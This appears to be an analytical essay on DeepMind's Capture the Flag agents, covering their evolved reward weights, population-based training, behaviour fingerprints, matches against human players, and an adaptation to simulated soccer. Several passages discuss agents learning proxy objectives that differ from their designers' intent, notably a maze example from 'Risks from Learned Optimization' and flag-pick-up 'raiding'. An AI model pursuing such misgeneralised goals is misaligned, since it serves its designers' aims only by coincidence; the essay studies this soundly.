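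Capture the Flag has roles too, since one player can attack while the other defends. Each FTW agent has its own reward table, but its partners change from match to match, and the outer loop rates it as though it were playing beside a copy of itself. A specialist defender would need a different kind of partner to score, so the scheme probably favours all-rounders over complementary pairs, even though separate tables would allow specialisation.

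The Capture the Flag scheme also differs from this theory because the FTW tables have no entry for winning. When the designer's own goal is among the candidate rewards, the best candidate can't do worse than that goal, because the search could always choose it. FTW lacks this guarantee, but the loss is small in practice, since an agent trained on match results alone learned nothing.

### Selecting, training and behaving

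The match result selects the agents and the internal reward trains them, but the two together don't determine what a trained policy will do in situations it never met in training, because many different networks can earn the same reward and win the same matches.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a maze. An agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and in training every door is red. It may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training score is the same either way. In a new maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned to go to red things still navigates competently, but it goes to the red objects instead of the doors its designers wanted it to reach.

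Capture the Flag has a similar ambiguity. On the indoor maps, each team's base room is always in that team's colour. A policy that heads for the opponents' flag would therefore earn nearly the same reward in training as one that heads for a room in the opponents' colour, and neither the event table nor the match results would distinguish the two. Testing them on a map with plain white rooms might reveal the difference.

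In DeepMind's public account of the project, Jaderberg and colleagues credit the agents with work that the researchers and the outer loop did. They write that learned reward signals allow agents to "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag". Each agent does have its own reward table, but the researchers put flag captures in it with a positive weight, and evolution in the outer loop adjusted only the size of that weight.

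Sorg and colleagues use "goals" for the rewards that a designer builds into an agent, and in that sense an FTW agent's table contains its goals. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word for an objective that a system itself uses when it searches through possible actions or plans. On their definition, one cannot tell from a system's behaviour whether it has a goal. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, without searching through actions or plans.

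It's unclear whether an FTW agent has a goal in this stricter sense. Its network estimates future internal reward, and Jaderberg and colleagues found single neurons that indicate facts such as a teammate holding the flag. The network therefore represents the state of the game and how promising it is, but it may not compare possible plans and pick the one that leads to the most captures. The agent may instead have learned a large set of effective responses to what it sees, which could let it chase flags equally well.

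### What match results can and cannot correct

The outer loop can correct the raider. If a generous pick-up weight makes an agent lose, its rating falls, and it eventually receives the policy and reward weights of an agent that wins more. Nobody has to notice the raiding or understand why it fails. No theorem guarantees that training on the substitute reward leads to winning, so this replacement process is the scheme's main protection. It works against any misleading weight that makes an agent lose enough matches.

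However, the outer loop selects agents only by comparing them with one another. If all 30 agents raid, they can all hold average ratings, and the loop has nothing better to copy until one of them plays differently. It also doesn't correct habits that have no effect on the results, such as pointless pick-ups once a match is safely won. Some faults can't be fixed by changing the weights in the table. For example, no weight depends on the score, so evolution cannot create a reward for protecting a narrow lead, however many matches the agents lose by attacking too late.

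Match results also provide no information about opponents or conditions absent from the training matches. Some unfamiliar conditions hurt performance only slightly. When Jaderberg and colleagues removed the opponents and asked pairs of agents to collect flags, FTW agents trained on the normal game captured an average of 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for FTW agents trained specifically for that task.

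Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to play repeatedly against a fixed pair of FTW agents on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. The testers studied which routes the agents preferred, drew maps and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. After six hours they were winning consistently. When the map changed for every match, as it had in training, they found no reliable strategy and won only 25% of the time. During training, no opponent had ever had hours to study the same two agents on the same map, so predictable routes had done the agents little harm and created little selection pressure against them in the outer loop.

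## What did the Capture the Flag rewards come to emphasize?

As training went on, the FTW agents' rewards shifted away from picking up the opponents' flag and towards tagging opponents and not conceding captures. The evidence for this shift is limited to three of the 13 reward weights, which Jaderberg and colleagues plotted over the 450,000 training matches. They also tracked how often the agents camped in the opponents' base, followed a teammate or defended their own base, and they link the late return of base defence to the growing penalty for conceding. The timing is consistent with that link, but several other things changed during the same period.

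### Three weights out of 13

| Event | Early in training | Later in training | Default Quake points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player picks up the opponents' flag | Large reward | Smaller reward | 1 |
| The player tags an opponent | Reward | About twice the early reward | 1, or 2 if the opponent is carrying the flag |
| The opponents capture the flag | Penalty | About twice the early penalty | 0 |

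Jaderberg and colleagues don't report how much the pick-up weight fell. They also don't specify which tagging weight they plotted, although the table has one for opponents who are carrying the flag and another for those who are not. A larger reward for tagging carriers would mainly encourage an agent to protect its flag, while a larger reward for tagging other opponents could just as easily make it attack more aggressively.

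The doubling may not mean that the weights themselves changed, either, because the plotted magnitudes are relative and the researchers don't say what they are relative to. Suppose each weight is shown as a share of the total for the whole table. If the pick-up weight is 6, the tagging reward and the concession penalty are 1 each and the other ten weights add up to 2, the total is 10 and tagging has a share of 10%. If the pick-up weight then falls to 1 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5 and tagging's share rises to 20%. The concession penalty's share would also double, although neither weight had changed.

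None of the eleven supplementary figures in the 2018 paper plots the other ten weights, and Jaderberg and colleagues describe the version of the figure in DeepMind's public account as showing "some of the internal rewards". The most important missing weight is the one for the player's own captures. A player that keeps picking up the flag but rarely gets it home can earn more than a more careful player if a pick-up is worth enough relative to a capture. A falling pick-up weight makes that less likely, but without the capture weight we can't tell whether the evolved rewards ever favored such a player, or when they stopped doing so. The weights for a teammate's captures, pick-ups and returns are also missing, so the figure doesn't show whether the agents came to earn more from their teammates' successes.

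Quake's default scheme awards no points for preventing a capture as such. A player who makes all five of their team's captures in a 6–5 defeat earns at least 35 points for the pick-ups and captures, while a player who makes both captures in a 2–1 win earns 14. The result depends on the difference between the two teams' captures, so conceding one matters as much as scoring one. If each capture by the opponents cost 6 points, the player in the win would score higher than the player in the defeat, with 8 points against −1.

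The growing penalty for conceding therefore moved the FTW rewards closer to what decides a match. The researchers had fixed the penalty's sign in advance, so evolution did not discover that conceding is bad.

### Sorting play into 32 behaviours

Reward weights describe what training encouraged, which may differ from what the agents did. To study the agents' play without defining tactics in advance, Jaderberg and colleagues used a program to group similar moments. They cut matches into clips of two seconds, or 30 decisions, so a five-minute match gives 150 clips per player. For every decision in a clip, they recorded 56 yes-or-no facts from the game engine. These cover the distances to other players, bases and flags, the kind of room the agent is in, who is visible, who holds each flag, and whether a tag, pick-up or capture has just happened.

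A clip described this way contains 1,680 values, many of them redundant. The researchers compressed it with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn together. One network turns the clip into a list of 128 numbers, and the other tries to rebuild the clip from that list. The rebuilding works only if the list keeps the clip's main features, so clips of similar play tend to get similar lists.

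The researchers then looked for groups among the lists from 400,000 clips. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds and assigns each clip to the cloud that most probably produced it. They used 32 clouds, which are the behaviour clusters. Some clusters correspond to tactics that human players use, such as waiting in a base or following a teammate. Others are common situations, such as crossing an empty room or waiting to reappear after a tag.

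For each agent, the clips came from 1,000 matches in which two copies of the agent played against two Bot 3s, scripted opponents at the middle of Quake's five skill levels. Keeping the opponents the same makes changes over time easier to interpret. If an agent defends its base more often after 400,000 training matches than after 200,000, stronger attackers in the test matches can't be the reason.

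The clusters are imperfect descriptions of tactics because they record where players are and what has just happened, so a player guarding a flag and a player loitering beside it can look the same for two seconds. The 56 facts also include several of the events in the reward table. A policy that tags more often will produce more clips with tags in them, so some connection between rewards and clusters is built into the method.

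### Camping, following and defending

The main figure shows three of the 32 clusters beside the reward weights. Opponent base camping, in which a player waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, emerged early. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Home base defence increased again towards the end.

Early camping is consistent with a large reward for picking up the flag. Suppose the flag will reappear in two seconds and carrying it home takes another 12 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the pick-up reward is 30 steps away and keeps 74% of its value, while the capture reward is 210 steps away and keeps 12%. If both rewards had the same weight, the pick-up would contribute about six times as much as the capture to the agent's return when it decides whether to wait. An agent that camps can collect pick-up rewards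 quickly even if it is still poor at getting the flag home.

But the pick-up reward can't be the whole explanation, because Jaderberg and colleagues observed camping only in agents with both the fast and the slow network, even though agents without the slow network evolved their rewards by the same process. Waiting for a flag means doing nothing useful for many steps, and the slow network was designed to keep actions coherent over such stretches. Camping may need both a reward for the pick-up and a network that can sustain the wait. The two versions evolved in separate populations, though, so their reward tables may have differed as well.

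None of the three plotted weights rises and falls with how often agents follow their teammates. In DeepMind's public account, Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline in following to improved cooperation, as the agents learned to complement each other. That makes sense in a team of two, where a player who follows the flag carrier leaves the base undefended. The inner loop could have learned this division of labour with the rewards unchanged, because splitting up led to more flags captured and fewer conceded. Alternatively, the rewards for a teammate's successes may have shrunk, but the figure omits those weights.

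### Human play and the agent at 200,000 matches

Counting how often a player's clips fall into each of the 32 clusters gives a profile of their play, which Jaderberg and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint. They made fingerprints for the FTW agent at several points in training and for human players, and compared them using the Hellinger distance. If one player spends a share pᵢ of the time in cluster i and the other a share qᵢ, the distance is

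H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

where Σ means adding up over all 32 clusters. The distance is 0 if the two players divide their time identically and 1 if they have no cluster in common. With only two clusters, a player who splits their time 50–50 and one who splits it 80–20 are 0.23 apart.

Of the versions compared, the agent played most like the human players after 200,000 training matches, roughly when it matched them in skill. In the ratings Jaderberg and colleagues published in the public account, the FTW agent passes the average human at about 100,000 matches and the strong humans at about 180,000. It then kept improving for another 250,000 matches while its play became less like that of the humans.

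Teammate following may have contributed to the resemblance, since it peaked around the middle of training and people do it too. But the distance combines all 32 clusters, so it doesn't show which behaviours were responsible. It also doesn't account for order, so two players who spend the same total time on each behaviour are identical by this measure, even if one switches between attacking and defending every few seconds and the other defends for the whole second half.

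The human and agent fingerprints may also come from different kinds of matches. The 40 human participants each played two matches against Bot 3 and then seven in mixed teams of people and agents, and they were not allowed to talk. If the human clips include the mixed matches, part of the distance reflects different opponents and teammates. Similar behaviour would not imply similar rewards either, so the comparison gives no evidence that people value a pick-up or a tag in the proportions shown in the agent's reward table at 200,000 matches.

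### Did the larger penalty bring back base defence?

Home base defence returned late in training, which Jaderberg and colleagues cautiously describe as "in line with" the larger penalty for conceding a capture. The connection is plausible because an agent that loses more from a concession has more reason to prevent one. But the only evidence is that two curves from one training process rise during the same period. The agents had also defended their base earlier in training, when the penalty was smaller, so the behaviour did not require a large penalty.

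The discount factor also weakens the proposed link. A defender at home meets an attacker before the attacker has carried the flag. If the carry takes 12 seconds, the opponents' capture is 180 steps away, and discounting shrinks the penalty to 16% of its full size. Raising the penalty from 2 to 4 then makes stopping the attacker worth about 0.33 more. The penalty is strongest just before the carrier reaches the attackers' base, at the other end of the map from the defender's base.

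The tagging reward also doubled, and agents receive it immediately after a tag, whereas the penalty comes later. If the reward rose from 1 to 2, tagging the attacker would be worth one point more, about three times the gain from the larger penalty. These numbers are invented, since the figure gives only relative magnitudes. A player who stays at home meets attackers and can tag them, so the tagging reward could have brought back base defence with little help from the penalty. The two weights rose together, so their effects are hard to separate.

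Base defence may also have increased for reasons that have little to do with either weight. A team can score only while its own flag is at its base, so defending the flag also protects the agent's chance of earning capture rewards. This defence became more valuable during training as the population got better at capturing flags, and a policy can learn to defend more even if its reward weights stay the same. Testing against the fixed Bot 3 opponents keeps conditions constant, but the policy still reflects what it learned against stronger opponents.

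The network's knowledge also changed during training. Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could read 200 facts about the game's past, present and near future from the network's internal activity, such as whether the agent would soon be in the opponents' base. Earliest in training, the classifier could read facts about the agent's own base, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate's situation came later. The shift in the rewards from pick-ups to tags resembles this order. Larger tagging rewards could have made the network learn more about tagging, or agents that already understood tagging could have gained more from being rewarded for it. The outer loop was also changing the learning rate and other settings during this time.

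A direct test would be to continue training two copies of an agent from late in training, one with the larger concession penalty and the other with the earlier, smaller one, keeping every other weight and setting the same. If the copy with the smaller penalty began to defend its base less often, the link between the penalty and defending would be much more convincing. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report such a test.

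A less precise comparison was possible using agents they had already trained. One population learned from Quake's default points, which have no concession penalty, and another used the same network and the same kind of training with evolved rewards. Comparing their fingerprints would show how the evolved rewards as a whole affected play, but the published fingerprints omit the first population. They do include an agent trained on default points by self-play, but that agent also had different training partners and its learning settings did not evolve. Any of these differences could affect how often it defends.

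### Weights that hitchhike on good policies

A slightly harmful reward weight can spread through the whole population if it belongs to an agent with a good policy, because copying passes on the policy and the reward table together. Geneticists call the equivalent process in living things hitchhiking. A useless gene variant can become common if it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, because the two are usually inherited together. Sexual reproduction gradually separates them by mixing the chromosomes of two parents, but Capture the Flag agents have only one parent, so a weight isn't separated from its policy in this way.

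Hitchhiking can produce changes as large as the published ones. Suppose the researchers drew each starting weight separately from the range of 0.1 to 10. Any weight in one agent's starting table then has about a 70% chance of being at least double or at most half the population's average. If that agent's descendants take over the population, the average weight for an event irrelevant to winning will probably change by a factor of two or more. Of three such weights, about two would be expected to change that much.

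The same reasoning applies to the large early weight on pick-ups. With 13 draws, the biggest weight in a typical starting table is around 7 or 8, while the middle of the range is 1, so a typical agent began with a strong emphasis on some event by chance. If one agent's lineage spread early because its policy was good, the population would seem to have developed a preference that actually came from that agent's starting draw. Any given event has only a one in 13 chance of getting the largest weight in a table, so luck is not an especially good explanation for pick-ups. But the researchers chose which three weights to plot, and a weight that moved noticeably was more likely to be worth showing.

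Hitchhiking is a less convincing explanation for large changes late in training if the population had by then descended from a single starting agent. The agents' tables would differ only through mutations of 20% at a time, so replacing one agent with another would usually change the averages only slightly. DeepMind's public account includes the family tree of the 30 agents, the kind of record needed to date these takeovers. With the full tables as well, a reader could check whether a weight rose step by step in many separate branches, as selection would tend to produce, or jumped when one branch displaced another.

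The fact that the changes make sense in the game is only weak evidence of progress. The penalty for conceding grew, and conceding does lose matches, but a growing pick-up reward would have been just as easy to explain, since nobody can score without first picking up the flag. Comparing separate populations would be a better check, and DeepMind later did so in soccer.

In the 2017 paper that introduced population-based training, Jaderberg and colleagues note that agents which get lucky while exploring are quickly copied, so the whole population benefits from their luck. This helps produce a strong agent, but it makes the surviving settings harder to interpret. In one experiment on image-generating networks, they started each combination of learning rates on five networks with different random starting parameters. A combination that did well in all five would be unlikely to owe its success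 to one lucky network. The 30 Capture the Flag agents each started with a randomly drawn reward table, and the tables were not repeated across agents in this way.

Evolved settings can be informative despite hitchhiking. When Jaderberg and colleagues applied the method to machine translation, the learning rate started small, jumped about a thousandfold and then declined. That closely resembles the schedule people had found through extensive tuning, even though this population also copied networks and settings together. Capture the Flag has no established reward schedule to compare with the evolved one. Selection also probably acts much more weakly on the reward for an uncommon event, which may hardly affect anything, than on a learning rate, which affects every update of the network.

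The 2017 experiments also suggest that the final reward weights may not be the best ones to train on from the beginning. On three-dimensional navigation and puzzle levels, agents whose settings changed during training did better than agents that used the final settings throughout, though those settings did not include reward weights. If reward weights behave similarly, a large pick-up reward might help a beginner, which first has to learn to find the flag, but distract an expert. Lowering the pick-up weight as the agent improved would then be correct, and neither the early nor the late value would be right for the game as a whole.

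One way to limit hitchhiking is to let rewards and policies evolve separately. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) did this at DeepMind with two games in which selfish play hurts the group. In Cleanup, five players collect apples, but the apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water source, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, the apples stop growing back if the players pick an area bare. Each player's reward was the apples it collected, minus any penalties, plus an internal reward. A small neural network computed the internal reward from how much each player had recently earned.

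These reward networks had their own population. For every match, the system drew five policies and gave them all the same randomly chosen reward network. It judged each policy by its own score and the reward network by the whole group's score. Since each reward network was used with many different policies, it could not spread just because it had been attached to one good policy. Wang and colleagues say they chose this design partly to keep the evolved rewards from being fitted to particular policies.

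The shared reward networks led to far more cooperation than rewards that each agent inherited along with its policy. In Cleanup, the inherited rewards did no better than having no internal reward when players met at random. But the shared version also gave all five players the same reward and selected it for the group's success. Both changes would favour cooperation even if hitchhiking had never been a problem, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage hitchhiking had done.

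Even when rewards were separated from policies, some of the evolved weights were not meaningful. The final layer of the reward network evolved differently in the two games, with one weight near zero in Cleanup and two large weights of opposite sign in Harvest. But the first-layer weights took more or less arbitrary positive values. Wang and colleagues explain that the players' partners were random, so there was little pressure on those weights to specialise. Some of the ten unplotted Capture the Flag weights may be equally arbitrary. The penalty when opponents return their own flag is a likely candidate, because the players who lost that flag have usually just been penalised for the tag that made them drop it.

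## Did evolving the rewards make the agents win more?

The evolved rewards probably helped the agents win, though some of the individual weights may have been accidents. The best evidence is a comparison of two populations with the same network design, one trained on Quake's default points and the other on evolved rewards. In a test without opponents, pairs of agents from the first population captured an average of 14 flags per match, and pairs from the second captured 23. However, Quake's points were a weak baseline, and no experiment trained agents on the final evolved weights from the start. A good fixed set of weights might have worked just as well.

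### Five versions of the agent

Jaderberg and colleagues trained five versions of their agent. In the table, PBT stands for population-based training, and the last column gives the results of the test without opponents.

| Version | Plays with and against | Reward | Network | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Match result only | One speed | Not reported |
| Self-play with Quake points | Copies of itself | Quake points | One speed | 9 |
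| PBT with Quake points | A population | Quake points | One speed | 14 |
| FTW without the slow network | A population | Evolved | One speed | 23 |
| Full FTW | A population | Evolved | Fast and slow | 37 |

Only the step from the third version to the fourth isolates the effect of the evolved rewards. Both versions use the same network, choose opponents in the same way, copy successful agents and tune settings such as the learning rate. The previous step, from self-play to a population, introduces more varied opponents, copying and tuning all at once. The last step replaces the network and apparently adds the external memory.

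The skill curves that Jaderberg and colleagues published in DeepMind's public account don't include a comparison that isolates the effect of evolving the rewards. They show the full FTW agent far above an agent trained by self-play with Quake points, but the two differ in their opponents, rewards and networks, so the gap can't be credited to the rewards alone.

The researchers also ran tournaments on new maps, some larger than any used in training. A program picked the players for both teams at random from the different versions of the agent and Quake's scripted bots, so an agent had to do well with unfamiliar teammates. Teams had one to four players, although the agents had trained only in pairs. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the combination of all the components performed best, but their discussion doesn't separate the contribution of the evolved rewards from the rest. The test without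 opponents gives a clearer comparison.

### Collecting flags without opponents

In this test, which the researchers call fetch, two copies of an agent have five minutes to capture as many flags as they can on an unfamiliar indoor map with no opponents. The researchers ran 10,000 of these matches. None of the five versions of the agent had trained on the task.

A pair of agents from the population trained on Quake points captured a flag about every 21 seconds. Evolving the rewards cut the time to 13 seconds, and adding the slow network cut it to eight. The agents trained on Quake points captured 14 flags per match, the same as Quake's scripted bots at every skill level. The bots had an advantage because they can read the map layout directly from the game, while the agents had to find their way from images.

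Evolved rewards raised the number of captures by 64%. The change from self-play to a population had raised it by 56%, and the two-speed network later raised it by 61%. On this test, the three improvements were of similar proportional size and together multiplied captures by about four. The network added 14 flags and the rewards added nine, but the network was improving an agent that already captured flags faster.

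The published results don't show why the evolved rewards helped here. The two weights known to have grown are for tagging opponents and conceding captures, neither of which can happen without opponents. Perhaps agents trained on Quake points wasted time looking for someone to tag, but the FTW agents also earned rewards for tagging. The rewards for a teammate's pick-ups and returns, which are worth nothing under Quake points, may have encouraged the agents to share the work. Or better rewards may have produced stronger opponents in training, so that every agent had to become quicker with the flag.

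The slow network's contribution is easier to interpret. Jaderberg and colleagues observed that pairs of full FTW agents coordinated their movements through the maze in a way the other versions did not. Only one player can carry the opponents' flag at a time, so it makes sense for the carrier's partner to wait at the opponents' base until the flag reappears. Only agents with the slow network did this.

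The researchers trained two further agents on fetch itself, with a reward of +1 for picking up or capturing a flag and no other rewards. The agent without the slow network captured 30 flags per match and the one with it captured 44, each seven more than its counterpart with evolved rewards. These agents had the advantage of training on the task used to test them, but a very simple reward chosen by hand was still enough for a task without opponents. If evolving the rewards has a special advantage, it should appear in the full game, where an agent has to balance attack and defence and the right weights are harder to guess.

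Fetch can't measure that balance. An agent that collects flags quickly might leave its own base open and lose, so the increase from 14 to 23 is evidence about one important skill but doesn't correspond to a particular chance of winning.

The 10,000 matches also measure the trained agents far more precisely than the training method, because replaying the same agents averages out luck in individual matches but not luck in training. Jaderberg and colleagues describe one series of these experiments on indoor maps and another on outdoor maps, with no repeated runs. The 30 agents in a population don't count as 30 separate attempts, because they copy one another. A second population trained on Quake points might have captured noticeably more or fewer than 14 flags. The nine-flag difference is large enough that luck seems unlikely to explain all of it, but estimating that probability would require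 more runs.

### What the Quake-points comparison leaves open

Quake's points are the scores players see on the scoreboard, and nobody designed them for training agents. They leave out seven of the 13 events in the FTW table, including every penalty. The comparison therefore changes both which events count and how much each one counts. People made the first change when they listed the 13 events and chose their signs, so evolution was responsible only for how much each event counts.

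A simple control would have separated the effect of the longer list of events from the effect of evolving their weights. The researchers could have trained a population on fixed rewards of +1 or −1 for each of the 13 events, using the signs they had already chosen. If those agents had also captured 23 flags, the benefit would have come from the longer list. If they had stayed near 14, much more of the benefit could be attributed to evolving the weights.

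Another missing experiment is to train a new population from the beginning with the final weights held fixed. Success would have shown that evolution had found 13 good weights that anyone could reuse. If the agents had done poorly, that would have suggested that the weights needed to change as the agents improved, which is plausible because changing settings did better than fixed ones in DeepMind's 2017 experiments.

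Researchers could also test the changing weights by recording them along one successful line of descent and applying the same sequence of changes to a new population. If this worked as well as live evolution, the benefit would come from the schedule of changes. If live evolution still did better, the benefit would come from adjusting each agent's rewards to what that agent had learned so far.

Different rewards might also help by making the population more varied. Thirty agents with different reward tables may develop a wider range of playing styles than 30 that all learn from Quake points, so each agent has to cope with more varied teammates and opponents. This could help even if none of the tables were better than Quake's, and it would not require evolution. To test this, the researchers could have given 30 agents different random tables and kept those tables fixed while copying and tuning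 everything else.

A difference in overall reward size alone is a less convincing explanation. The population trained on Quake points could tune its learning rate and the weight of the training term that keeps actions varied, which gave it some way to correct a poor scale.

The discount factor also limits the conclusion. Every version used 0.99, which greatly reduces the value of a distant capture. A larger reward for captures can compensate for some of that loss. A discount factor closer to 1 might have done the same for Quake's points, leaving evolved rewards with less to improve.

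The discount factor did even more harm to the version that learned from match results alone. That version also had no population and no tuning of its settings. A fairer trial would have given it a longer horizon and the same kind of population as the later versions.

The gap between 14 and 23 flags is good evidence that agents learned better from the FTW rewards than from Quake's, but weaker evidence that the rewards had to evolve. Even if a fixed set of reward weights would have worked equally well, someone would have had to find it by hand, whereas evolution found usable weights while the agents were learning to play.

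### Matches against people

The tournament against people shows how strong the agents became, but it can't show whether evolving the rewards helped, because all the agents in it had evolved rewards. It included full FTW agents and FTW agents without the slow network, but no agents trained on Quake points.

The 40 participants had experience with first-person video games and played in five groups of eight. A program assigned them to teams with other people and with agents, without telling them which were which. Jaderberg and colleagues found that a pair of FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than a pair of people, or about one more every 19 seconds. No pair of people beat a pair of FTW agents, and teams of one person and one agent did so only 5% of the time.

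Synced (2019), an AI news site, gave Elo ratings of about 1,600 for the FTW agents, 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. Because teammates' ratings add up, two strong players would be 600 points behind two FTW agents and should win about 3% of their matches. A strong player with an FTW partner would be only 300 points behind and should win about 15%, while an average player with the same partner should win about 4%. Four in five participants were average players, so mixed teams should win about 6% of their matches overall, close to the observed 5%. This agreement gives some support for adding ratings together, but it isn't an independent check, since the researchers calculated the human ratings from tournament matches.

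Slashdot's *DeepMind's AI Agents Exceed 'Human-Level' Gameplay In Quake III* (2018) quotes a report in The Verge that gave teams of agents a 74% chance of winning, strong human players 52% and average human players 43%. These appear to be averages over all the opponents and teammates that each group met, so the 52% isn't strong players' win rate against FTW agents. Some of their wins may have come with an FTW agent as a partner or against two other people, which could be why the contest looks much closer here than in the other figures.

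The strong group consisted of the eight participants who performed best, a fifth of the total. If the researchers used the same tournament matches to select and rate these players, some of the eight probably owed their place partly to luck. Their rating of 1,300 would then be a little too high, and the agents' real lead would be slightly larger than the measured lead.

Other conditions favoured the agents. Each participant played only nine matches, while each agent had played about 450,000. Participants were also not allowed to talk, as people normally do in a team game. The agents could not talk either, but they had learned to play without it. Jaderberg and colleagues report that, in a survey afterwards, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

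### Professional players with time to practise

Practice and conversation helped considerably. The two professional games testers, who could talk freely, won 25% of their matches on changing maps and drew 6.3%. If a draw counts as half a win, each tester was about 80 Elo points below the agents, compared with 300 for the strong tournament players. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and different numbers of matches, but the testers were clearly much closer to the agents.

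The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum pointed out that the testers' consistent wins on a fixed map, after six hours of practice, appeared only in the journal article's supplementary material. The main text of the 2018 paper also omits these wins and gives only the 25% win rate after twelve hours of practice. Both results are accurate, but a reader who saw only the 25% figure would overestimate how hard the agents were to beat.

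The fixed map gave the testers an advantage the agents could not match, because the testers compared notes and changed their plan between matches, while the agents' networks did not change after training. An agent that kept learning might have started to vary its routes, but the researchers did not try this. The result therefore shows a weakness in two finished agents and leaves open whether the training method could have corrected it.

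The testers' success also shows that the agents' reflexes alone were not enough to win. On the fixed map, the agents aimed as well and reacted as quickly as they did elsewhere, but still lost to people who knew which way the agents would go.

### Aim and reaction time

The agents did have better reflexes. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 80% of the FTW agents' attempted tags succeeded, compared with 48% of people's. After an opponent first appeared at close range, the agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag, while people took 559. For successful tags, the averages were 233 and 627 milliseconds. Strong human players were not significantly faster than average ones, so reaction speed doesn't seem to explain why some people played better than others.

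These times depend on more than reaction speed. An opponent counts as a possible target only when near the centre of the player's view, and a player who happens to be facing the right way needs less time to aim. In both human and agent matches, opponents reached the centre of view in under 200 milliseconds on average, sometimes only because of how the players were already moving.

People had advantages too. They saw a sharper picture that updated 60 times a second instead of 15, and they could aim more finely than the agents, which could turn only by fixed amounts. Tags from more than five map units away made up 17% of the people's tags but only 0.5% of the agents'. The agents' 84 by 84 pixel image probably makes distant opponents harder to see and hit.

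To test how much the agents depended on their aim, the researchers randomly cancelled some of their successful tags in games against mid-level scripted bots. Reducing the agents' accuracy from 80% to 40%, which is below the human level, lowered their chance of winning from about 100% to 90%. With roughly human accuracy, the agents still beat these bots more often than people did.

In the same results, however, agents impaired to that level of accuracy led the bots by about as many flags, on average, as people did. On this measure, aim could explain most of the difference between agents and people. But the agents had learned to play with a disc gadget that hit four times in five, and the researchers gave them no chance to adapt to worse aim. An agent that trained with poor aim might avoid fights and rely more on getting past its opponents. The impairment test therefore gives a lower limit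 on how well an agent with human aim could play.

The researchers tested response times in a similar way, by randomly blocking attempts to tag. Raising the average time for a successful tag to 375 milliseconds didn't change the agents' win rate against the scripted bots, but at 448 milliseconds the win rate fell to 85%. The human average is 627 milliseconds, and the experiment couldn't show how the agents would do at that speed, because blocking more than nine in ten attempts didn't give a useful measure of slower play. The bots were also weak enough that the agents could get much worse before they began to lose.

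A later experiment dealt with several of these problems. In DeepMind's public account, Jaderberg and colleagues describe training new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay of four steps at 15 decisions a second. If this delay simply added to the original agents' response time, the total would be about 525 milliseconds, close to the 559 that people took. Because the agents trained with the delay from the start, they could learn to allow for it, for example by predicting where an opponent would be.

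| Human players | Win rate against delayed agents |
|---|---|
| Professional testers | 30% |
| Strong players | 21% |
| Intermediate players | 12% |

The delayed agents still won more often than any of these groups. The testers' 30% win rate was only slightly above the 25% they had managed on changing maps against agents without a delay. This suggests that fast reactions gave the original agents a modest advantage at most. The comparison is loose because the public account doesn't give the number of matches the testers played against the delayed agents or how long they practised.

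The change looks larger for strong players, whose 21% win rate is well above the 3% expected from the earlier ratings for two strong people against two FTW agents. But some of those wins may have come in mixed teams, because DeepMind's chart of the matches includes delayed agents as teammates as well as opponents. A person with an agent for a partner should win more often, so without separate results for all-human teams, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the delay.

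In the same chart, people and delayed agents made similar numbers of tags, so the agents no longer had an obvious advantage in fights. But the agents picked up, captured and recovered more flags. Finding good routes, arriving at the right moment and dividing the work with a teammate could all produce that difference without superhuman aim.

The delayed agents would also be useful for studying the rewards. In the original population, the reward for tagging grew while agents became very accurate, and attempting a tag is more worthwhile for a player who succeeds 80% of the time than for one who succeeds 48% of the time. A population with slower responses might have evolved a smaller reward for tagging and a larger one for carrying flags. DeepMind's account does not include the delayed agents' reward weights, so it is unknown whether this happened.

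## How was the scheme adapted to simulated soccer?

In 2019, Liu and colleagues at DeepMind applied the scheme to a soccer game they had built. They kept the inner and outer loops, but also used evolution to tune how heavily each part of the reward discounts the future. They changed the copying step so that an agent could copy another agent's policy without copying all of its reward weights.

### The game

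Two teams of two play in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of moving bodies. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn on the spot and push down to jump. It kicks by spinning fast enough to hit the ball with an arm. Players pass through one another, so the game needs no rules about fouls, and a ball that leaves the pitch returns automatically. The players and the ball start in random positions on a pitch that varies in size from 20 by 15 metres to 28 by 21 metres.

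A soccer match ends with the first goal, or in a draw after 45 seconds. Players choose a new action every 0.05 seconds, so each makes 900 decisions in a full-length match, a fifth as many as in Capture the Flag. Instead of interpreting images, each player receives 93 numbers that describe its own movement and the positions of the ball, the goals, the corners and the other players.

Soccer requires more delicate control than Capture the Flag, because an agent has to choose three continuous quantities at each step instead of picking from a list of actions. The inner loop therefore trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from a given action, and adjusts the policy toward actions with higher estimates. Both networks learn from a store of recent play, so an agent can learn from the same moment more than once. Agents don't receive the identities of their teammates and opponents,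 but in some versions the critic has a memory and can estimate the other players' strength from their behaviour.

### Four reward channels

The internal reward has four components, or reward channels, each with its own weight.

| Channel | What the agent receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A reward when its team scores | At most once a match |
| Conceding | A penalty when the opponents score | At most once a match |
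| Speed towards the ball | The player's own speed in the direction of the ball, or 0 if it is moving away | Every step |
| Speed of the ball towards the goal | The ball's speed in the direction of the opponents' goal | Every step |

Because the first goal ends the match, scoring means winning and conceding means losing. An agent with equal weights on these two channels, tiny weights on the speed channels and almost no discounting would effectively train on the match result. Evolution can therefore bring an agent's reward close to the designers' objective, unlike in Capture the Flag.

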